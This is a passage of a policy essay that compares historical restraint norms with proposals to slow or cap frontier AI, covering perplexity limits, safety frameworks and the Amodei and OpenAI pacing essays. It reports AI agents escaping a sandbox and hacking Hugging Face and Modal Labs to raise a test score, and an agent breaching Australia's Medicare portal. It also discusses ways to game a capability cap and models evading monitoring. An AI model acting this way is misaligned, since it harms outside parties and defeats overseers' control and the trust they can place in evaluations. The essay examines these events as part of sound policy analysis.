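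More than 160 states joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and members have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties fell steeply until about 2013, then rose again as wars multiplied. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined. Russia has laid mines on a vast scale in Ukraine, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty. All five border Russia, and mines had become useful to them again. Campaigners and middle powers could create a treaty that the largest armies opposed, but members' commitment to it depended partly on feeling safe.

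### Two pauses in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or drug resistance and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses.

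About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that voluntary guidelines would become law. Most of the others came to accept precautions because lawyers warned them that they could be sued if someone in a laboratory fell ill, and because Sydney Brenner and others proposed using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The meeting then agreed to let most experiments resume, with stricter precautions for riskier ones.

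No one is known to have broken the seven-month pause. The US National Institutes of Health turned the precautions into rules in 1976 and could withhold money from laboratories that ignored them. The following year, a team in San Francisco still used an unapproved piece of DNA in the race to clone the insulin gene. The rules were loosened as evidence grew that most of the work was safe. Scientists had created this restraint largely by themselves, but it was temporary and let them resume work quickly.

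Mirror life involves a longer pause. The molecules of living things come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each. A bacterium built from the opposite forms might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that normally kill bacteria. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism could cause lethal infections and spread unchecked. They asked researchers not to make one, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala, had given up her own work towards a mirror cell.

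The warning led to meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Most of the resistance was about which research to restrict. Mirror-image molecules could make long-lasting drugs, and the 38 scientists did not want to stop work on them. But some of the same research, such as building a mirror version of the machinery that makes proteins, would also make a mirror bacterium easier to build. The scientists thought in 2024 that one was at least ten years away, so the pause has not yet been tested on anyone who is close to succeeding and badly wants to continue.

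### What five cases can show

| Technology | Who proposed restraint | Who resisted | What weakened the resistance | How well the restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Governments, in 1899 and again between 1919 and 1925 | The US army's chemical branch, manufacturers and veterans' groups | Fear of retaliation, and officers' dislike of gas | It failed in 1915, held between the main armies in Europe in 1939–45, and has failed several times since |
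| Biological weapons | Meselson and other scientists, then Nixon | The Joint Chiefs | Low military value, and fear of a cheap weapon spreading | Well for use, badly for secret Soviet production |
| Landmines | Aid groups and the Red Cross, then Canada and other middle powers | The largest military powers | Civilian injuries and doubts about military value, though the largest powers stayed out | Well among members until some felt threatened by Russia |
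| Recombinant DNA | The scientists doing the research | Some leading biologists | Legal risk and safer methods | Well, for seven months, with looser rules afterwards |
| Mirror life | Scientists in the field and related ones | Some researchers, over where to draw the line | Severe possible harm, and an exemption for useful molecules | Too early to tell |

No one kind of maker appears in every row. Scientists started three of the five efforts without a mass movement, so mass protest is not always necessary. The consent of the great powers is not necessary either, if the aim is only to get a treaty signed. Five cases can disprove a claim that restraint always needs a particular maker, but these differ in too many other ways to prove that any maker caused it. They also influenced one another. The Franck report used poison gas as its model for the atomic bomb, and the scientists who warned about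 mirror life knew the history of Asilomar well.

Restraint was easiest when those who accepted it gave up little. Nixon still had nuclear weapons after renouncing biological ones, Canada could do without mines, and molecular biologists could soon resume their experiments. The nuclear norm is unusual because the United States was planning to defend Europe with the weapon that others wanted to forbid.

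Studying only successes would hide how much it mattered what states had to give up. Determined campaigners or skilful diplomats took part in nearly every success, but also in many failures. The 1899 conference that banned gas shells also imposed a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, and within two decades aircraft were bombing cities. In the 1930s the main naval powers accepted a clear and humane rule that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first making sure that the crews were safe. But a submarine that surfaced to obey the rule could easily be sunk, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

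## What a norm against deploying some AI capabilities would forbid

The nuclear taboo forbids a single act that the whole world would know about if a state committed it, and AI has no equivalent act. Companies deploy new models every few months, mostly for harmless work, and a norm against all deployment would require them to give up far more than Nixon did when he renounced biological weapons. A norm of restraint for AI would have to be limited to particular capabilities or uses. Four candidates are letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, releasing models that help make biological weapons, using a model to build its successor without a check, and training any model above a certain level of general ability.

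### Using a bomb and deploying a model

| Point of comparison | Using a nuclear weapon in war | Deploying an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of a breach | The world would know almost at once | Outsiders see a public release, but not use inside a company |
| Bright line | An explosion is either nuclear or it isn't | Dangerous abilities grow by degrees |
| Who holds the technology | Nine states | Dozens of companies, and anyone who downloads an open model |
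| Everyday benefits | None | Research, medicine, business and much else |
| Shared memory of disaster | Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Bravo | No disaster that killed large numbers of people |
| Fear of retaliation | Strong between nuclear-armed states | Weak, because rivals mostly respond by deploying models of their own |

Secret use is an especially hard problem for a norm, because people cannot condemn what they do not know about. A company can use a model to write software, run experiments or help design other models for months before any customer sees it. Outsiders know how three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026 performed only because the AI company Anthropic, which made them, chose to publish measurements of them on 4 December. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the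 best model Anthropic had released.

Inspection helps only partly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world cannot see what happens inside AI labs. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk staff. Those evaluators might catch a breach, but a norm works through wider disapproval, so they would also need to be free to describe what they found.

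The number of actors that hold a dangerous capability matters less at the frontier than a year or two behind it. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable models that companies built in 2023 and two that governments built. Few of those companies could afford the chips to train the most advanced models. But many models one generation behind are free to download, and users can cheaply remove their safeguards. Restraint by the leading companies could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but probably not for long.

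Competition also discourages a company from holding back a model, because it risks losing customers to a company that doesn't. Nuclear deterrence has the opposite effect, since a state that used a nuclear weapon would risk a nuclear attack in return. A company might still hold back for fear that an uncontrollable model would harm it along with everyone else. But it would have to believe in that danger before seeing it happen, whereas governments already know that a nuclear missile would explode.

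### Nuclear launch and biological weapons

A rule that AI must never decide to launch nuclear weapons would require almost no sacrifice. No business depends on letting AI make that decision, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control over it in 2024. It would also extend Truman's rule of August 1945, which reserved the decision for one person, the president.

It is hard to define what counts as deciding. A president with a few minutes to respond to an attack warning might rely on AI to identify the missiles, predict their targets and recommend a reply. A human would still give the order, but would have little basis for rejecting the recommendation. Foreign governments could not inspect the software, so they would have to rely on each other's assurances that they were following the rule. The rule would also not cover most of what people fear from AI.

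In their safety frameworks, some AI companies treat certain capabilities as intolerably risky without sufficient safeguards, according to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The report describes a possible test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, with and without access to a model, and researchers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

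The result is a percentage, and someone has to decide what percentage is too high. The percentage will also depend on who the novices are and how hard they try to get around the safeguards. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role governments and companies expected them to play.

Even so, this candidate norm resembles the nuclear taboo more closely than it first appears, at least for models that anyone can download. Publishing such a model is public and irreversible, and outsiders can then test it. Campaigners would not need to create a new stigma, since most governments already condemn biological weapons. The norm would burden developers of open models and researchers who use them for legitimate biology. As Klyman and Piliero point out, a system that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist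 make a neurotoxin.

### Models that build their successors

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to rule out "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", in which AI systems design better AI systems that then design still better ones. His reason is that researchers are still unsure whether they can make AI reliably follow human intentions (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A flaw in one model could pass to the next before anyone noticed it.

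Companies already use AI heavily to develop AI, so a norm could not simply forbid it. It would have to specify what the human check involves, who carries it out and whether they can stop the work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one. A procedural rule could draw a fairly clear line even though the underlying ability grows by degrees, because whether outside evaluators approved the model before it started work is a yes-or-no question.

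A company could satisfy such a rule on paper while its staff approved work they no longer understood. This would be easier to spot if the company tracked, as Anthropic proposes to do, how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. But METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. Secrecy matters most for this candidate because all the forbidden activity would take place inside the company, and a company that obeyed the rule could not tell whether its rivals were doing the same.

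### A cap on general capability

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Before passing each limit, a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier.

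Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower scores are better. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, by giving each possible token a probability. To score the model, researchers take text the model was not trained on and look up the probability, *p*, that it gave to each token that actually came next. The average of −log *p* over the text is the model's log-perplexity, also known as its pretraining loss, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens.

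*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most other techniques merely harness the intelligence that a model gains from learning to predict. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI's newest models have a log-perplexity below 0.8 on some of the company's own code, compared with about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that this score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

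*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones. At the recent rate, a model at 0.80 would reach 0.70 in about eight months. The trend may be less dramatic than it looks, because the test text was small. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

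A limit set as a single number is less clear than it looks, because companies do not yet measure that number in the same way. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict, which makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Scoring all models on the same text, per character instead of per token, would remove this particular distortion.

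Kaplan's reply of 4 December welcomed the proposal but raised three objections. The first is that perplexity does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a cap would have stopped the weaker model first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that o3's loss was also about the same as GPT-4o's. OpenAI's own data support Kaplan here. Mowshowitz notes that, by this measure, pretraining hardly improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so a cap just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed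 nearly all of that period's progress.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily change its training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the model. His third is that capping only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

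*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a developer could game such a limit. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing one. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, and that these unused methods could cause a sudden jump in ability if the limit were loosened or a company broke it. They still think a limit would be worth having if a reasonable third party enforced it, because it would gain time and companies could improve the standard later.

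Kaplan's extra measures would make the limit more accurate but harder for the public to follow. "Ban the bomb" spread partly because anyone could tell whether a government had obeyed it. Few people know what a log-perplexity of 0.70 means, and fewer could judge four measurements at once. If a cap restrains anyone, it will probably do so as a technical agreement among companies, at least at first.

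Pachocki's proposed cap also differs from the nuclear taboo because it would limit development, whereas the taboo covers only use. In this respect it is closer to the Baruch Plan, or to the 1972 treaty on biological weapons, which did not provide for inspections. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on their post, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the principle, since a temporary limit can still stop a dangerous model, but it is fair about a proposal that does not yet give a number.

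### Could the incidents of 2026 change opinion?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

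Like the Bravo test, the breach affected people in another country who had no say in what an American organization was doing. But the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew came home visibly ill, and independent scientists could measure strontium in children's teeth. A person whose records an AI agent has opened may feel nothing and usually relies on the company or the government to tell them. Any anger is therefore likely to come later and fade sooner.

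The obvious demand after Bravo was to stop the explosions, while the natural demand after the Medicare breach was for better security and faster reporting, neither of which requires anyone to leave a capability unused. Another incident in 2026 did lead to restraint. In September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off environment for training, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", as Altman and Brockman put it. That was one company's temporary decision, more like the biologists' pause before Asilomar than a taboo.

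No AI incident has come close to the human toll of Hiroshima. But Hiroshima alone did not produce a taboo, since a large majority of Americans approved of the atomic bombings soon afterwards. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich calls it too simple to say that the shock of the bombings convinced leaders to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. A norm on AI may not have to wait for a catastrophe. Even a catastrophe would not guarantee one, because campaigners would still have to persuade people that a particular capability was to blame, and not just a careless company.

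### Does the nuclear analogy help?

Klyman and Piliero think the differences between nuclear weapons and AI matter more than the similarities. A nuclear power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can look for those activities. AI has no separate harmful mode for them to look for. Reactors and centrifuges are also hard to move across a border unnoticed, whereas anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it.

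Klyman and Piliero see one important similarity between nuclear weapons and AI, since both depend on scarce physical inputs. Bombs need enriched uranium and AI needs advanced chips, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. But they conclude that governments should mostly restrict what people do with AI and worry less about who has it. One of their models for this is the agreement between the American and Soviet navies to avoid dangerous manoeuvres at sea, which did not depend on what ships either side built.

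Röhrlich objects that the lines drawn for nuclear technology look clear only in hindsight. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where peaceful use ended, and governments adopted the rules they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. The founders of the nuclear order were as unsure about the future of their technology as policymakers are about AI. If she is right, the lack of an obvious line for AI today is no reason to give up on drawing one.

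The argument over peaceful nuclear explosions supports her, since American officials in the 1960s had to insist that every nuclear explosion counted as a weapon. But instruments could at least detect those explosions. People drawing a line for AI would have to base it on tests and procedures, which companies could dispute or quietly change. The nuclear analogy is therefore a poor guide to designing inspections. It is more useful for understanding how people come to reject a use of a technology they cannot abolish, and Klyman and Piliero want the same kind of rejection for AI.

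### Carlsmith on restraint

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, considers restraining AI development, a broader question than which uses to forbid. He thinks safe development depends on progress in safety methods, the ability to judge risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it. He argues that safety work takes time, even if AI does most of it. In his view, critics who accept that humanity might need a slowdown to survive but still reject restraint are in effect saying that "our plan is to die".

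This argument supports developing the ability to stop more strongly than it supports stopping now. Carlsmith calls developing that ability "building the brakes" and thinks the case for it is quite strong. Critics can reply that a particular mechanism for stopping might fail or make things worse, and he takes that objection seriously. International restraint could concentrate power in a few hands or give authoritarian governments an advantage. A badly run attempt could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.

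Chips give governments some leverage, because advanced AI needs a lot of them and they come from a specialized supply chain. Improvements in algorithms are much harder to police, and they let any chips that escape the controls produce more capable AI. An agreement between countries that distrust each other may therefore become less effective the longer it lasts.

Carlsmith also distinguishes "red-lighting", which means halting progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving further steps once they are safe enough. OpenAI's evolving limits would require repeated decisions about what is safe enough, whereas the nuclear taboo doesn't require anyone to decide when breaking it becomes safe. An international body making these decisions might need to see each country's algorithms, which governments and companies would be reluctant to share. Governments could begin with a halt and settle the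 rest later, but Carlsmith warns that if some progress continued despite the halt, they might soon have to decide what to allow.

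## AI researchers and companies as makers of restraint

The atomic scientists could advise the American government but could not withhold the bomb from it, because the state owned the laboratories and the uranium. General Groves could hold Szilard's petition until it no longer mattered. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, had to hide his reasons from his colleagues. AI companies own their models, so a chief executive can withhold one without military approval. Their employees can publish open letters, or resign and tell reporters why.

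The people who build AI could therefore do what Truman did after Nagasaki and leave a capability unused. This has to happen before customers and rivals get used to having it, and the builders know about it first. Their warnings are also persuasive, because a company that warns people about its own product seems to be speaking against its interest. A small group may be enough to start with, since only eleven scientists signed the letter that began the seven-month pause in recombinant DNA research.

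Amodei (2026) describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how one company's restraint could spread to others, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have told them this. This process relies on competition for scarce researchers, so a rival might copy the practice without believing in it.

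Physicists had a similar freedom for a few months in 1939, before governments took charge of their work. Szilard asked colleagues in several countries not to publish results that might help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the Americans then saw little point in holding back their own papers. AI companies face the same problem, since each can withhold only its own models.

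### Holding models back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI published only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

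The nine-month delay cost OpenAI little, since it was not selling the model. It did not stop two young researchers from Brown University from publishing their own copy in August, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. A student in Munich who had also tried to copy GPT-2 decided against publishing after talking to OpenAI's staff and others. But to prevent any copy from being published, OpenAI would have had to persuade everyone who could spend $50,000 on making one.

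Anthropic made a costlier choice in 2022, when it kept the first version of its chatbot, Claude, for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took most of the new market. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that it was no longer as far ahead of publicly available AI. By waiting, Anthropic may have given up the lead in chatbots, but it said little about its decision at the time, so rivals had no example to follow.

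Some companies have tried to limit a model to selected users, which works only if they keep the model on their own computers. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it online. That July, Meta let almost anyone download the next version.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software. Anthropic offered it only to selected companies and organizations that could fix the flaws before attackers found them. OpenAI soon restricted a security model of its own to vetted users. This is the best example so far of one AI company following another's restraint, although both could still earn money from the users they chose. Anthropic also said it wanted to make models of this class widely available once it had better safeguards, and by November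 it had released a stronger model, Fable 5.2, to the public. The restriction gave defenders a head start, but nobody treated the capability as something a company should never sell.

### Safety frameworks and their revisions

A safety framework is a company's published plan for what it will do if its models become dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Amodei's account of a race to the top would predict imitation on this scale.

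These frameworks have changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI took similar precautions with a product that July. Both companies still sold their products, so they gave up some money and convenience but very little time. If a norm is forming here, it is that a company should not release such a model without safeguards. This is close to one of the candidate norms for AI.

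The promises that would have constrained companies most have been the least durable. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally, arguing that the world would be no safer if one careful company stopped while others carried on. That may well be true, but it makes a company's restraint depend on its rivals, and the original promise was attractive because it applied whatever they did.

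### What employees can do

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the day it was published, all from companies building frontier models, and Willison (2026) gives a later figure of 1,324.

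Szilard's final petition had 70 signatures, and the government officials who read it could ignore it. The 2026 letter was public from the start, and its signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. It said it expected that the world would at some point "need to pace the rate of AI advancement", in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

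Management could easily support the letter because it did not yet call for any company to slow down, and signing it did not require anyone to give anything up. It called for what Carlsmith calls building the brakes, but did not specify who would use them or when. The letter is good evidence that people at rival companies share a worry, but a restraint norm would also require them to agree on what nobody should do.

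A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if they all held back, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. OpenAI's pause is consistent with this, because a company that has just lost control of its agents has its own reasons to stop.

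Employees can also resign. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* quotes him accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei called for a slowdown a few days later. He gave other reasons, so the timing shows only that he was already under pressure.

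Until 2024, employees who left OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI ended the practice after journalists reported it.

Employees can force a company to change its policy when enough of them act together. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but other contractors continued the work, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025. When the Pentagon punished Anthropic in 2026 for refusing some military uses of its models, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI publicly urged their own employers to resist similar pressure. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* notes that both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement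 Anthropic had rejected.

The most effective staff revolt in the AI industry was about reinstating a chief executive, not restraining the technology. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within days. Unlike the scientists who signed Szilard's petition, many of these employees had money at stake, because they owned part of OpenAI and were about to have a chance to sell shares.

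### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The Hugging Face incident also alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the entire internet.

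He also explained why he had not supported earlier calls for a pause. In 2023, models could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so safety researchers would have had little to study during one. Today's models give them plenty to study, and he thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. He was not asking anyone to stop training models.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

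Leaders of the other companies replied within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), posted "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed by early afternoon. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman had also told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

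Seventeen days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It called for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The other companies had now endorsed a version of Amodei's first step. But President Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no law enforced it, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's agents began hacking other companies.

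On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, in which he set out principles for a US law and described what Anthropic was already doing. The details of Anthropic's measures in the table come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

| Subject | What Amodei wants the law to do | What Anthropic has done so far |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Require companies to give them employee-like access | Begun working with them |
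| Using a new model to help build the next one | Impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days | Adopted a 14-day wait, which may grow |
| Training | Let the government block it when it is too risky | Delayed the next model by at least six weeks, to January |
| Release | Let the government block it when it is too risky | Paused the general release of new frontier models |

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei defending the six-week delay as "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another. During the delay, Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. Amodei said no incident had forced the delay. If so, it is better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, which followed accidents.

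The 14-day wait is much weaker. It is at most a quarter of what Amodei thinks the law should require, and a company could easily spend two weeks testing a new model anyway. Pausing general release is harder to assess, because a company can stop selling a model while its own engineers keep using it. Anthropic says it also delayed the full internal use of one model. Withholding models only from customers would do nothing about AI that builds its own successors, and would leave outsiders with fewer models to examine.

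Rivals responded to the November essay with more statements. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe a statement by Altman and Brockman proposing shared limits on superintelligence. Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. VandeHei and Allen report no new statement from Musk, and none of the responses they describe matched Anthropic's waiting period or training delay. Eleven weeks after the September essay, they found no new laws and no real enforcement.

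### Competition and money

Anthropic went public in November 2026 in a record share sale. In its prospectus, according to Basu, the company described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors knew about the risks but bought the shares to make money. The Straits Times attributes the gap between the 14-day wait and Amodei's recommendation to the pressure on companies to keep pace and satisfy investors.

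In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. A leading company can gain from a general slowdown because its rivals have less chance to overtake it. That would explain Amodei's call for a slowdown even if he had no concern for safety, but not why Altman and Musk supported him.

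Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives it some protection from its shareholders. Its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit, so they can hold a model back but are not obliged to. Doing so has not hurt the company's share price so far. Its shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delays, though share prices move for many reasons and investors may have thought that six weeks didn't matter.

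Amodei also admits that his race to the top works better for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff because Anthropic draws others into a race to build superintelligence while raising their safety practices only to a level that is still "woefully inadequate". He also suspects that some job candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want to fit in there. If so, rivals could be overestimating how much researchers care about the practices they copy.

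Agreement between the companies would ease the competitive pressure, but competition law makes it risky. The biologists at Asilomar could agree on rules at a conference, whereas companies that met and agreed to delay their products might have to defend the agreement in court. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

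### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, accuses Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules it works under to suit itself. In a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen, he says Amodei's plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when they sell a single family of models. Sacks thinks the plan could not work at all for the many small, customized models that businesses increasingly use.

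Smaller companies have some reason to worry. In August 2026 the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies and produced a voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy with the framework. But it came from the administration Sacks advises, so the problem is not unique to Amodei's plan.

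A law could exempt small models, which would answer much of Sacks's objection. But the exemption would also cover models that people can download and strip of their safeguards, which safety advocates consider a serious danger. Lawmakers will have to decide how much of that danger to accept in order to spare small developers the cost.

Amodei has asked for some things that a company seeking protection would not want. He says obeying the new law should not shield AI companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws "in most areas", which leaves room for argument about the exceptions.

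In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic's training delay partly passes that test. The delay would be more convincing if it were longer or if Anthropic had clearly lost business because of it.

Self-interest among its advocates would not prevent a norm from forming. The Soviet Union stood to gain from a ban on nuclear weapons, but many people who signed the Stockholm Appeal sincerely supported one. Suspicion of Soviet motives still held the cause back in the West, and suspicion of AI executives may do the same to theirs. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi 2026) reported in October that politicians in Washington were losing patience with the executives and had come to see them as a "monumental political liability". Campaigners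 with no shares in an AI company might make the same argument more successfully.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

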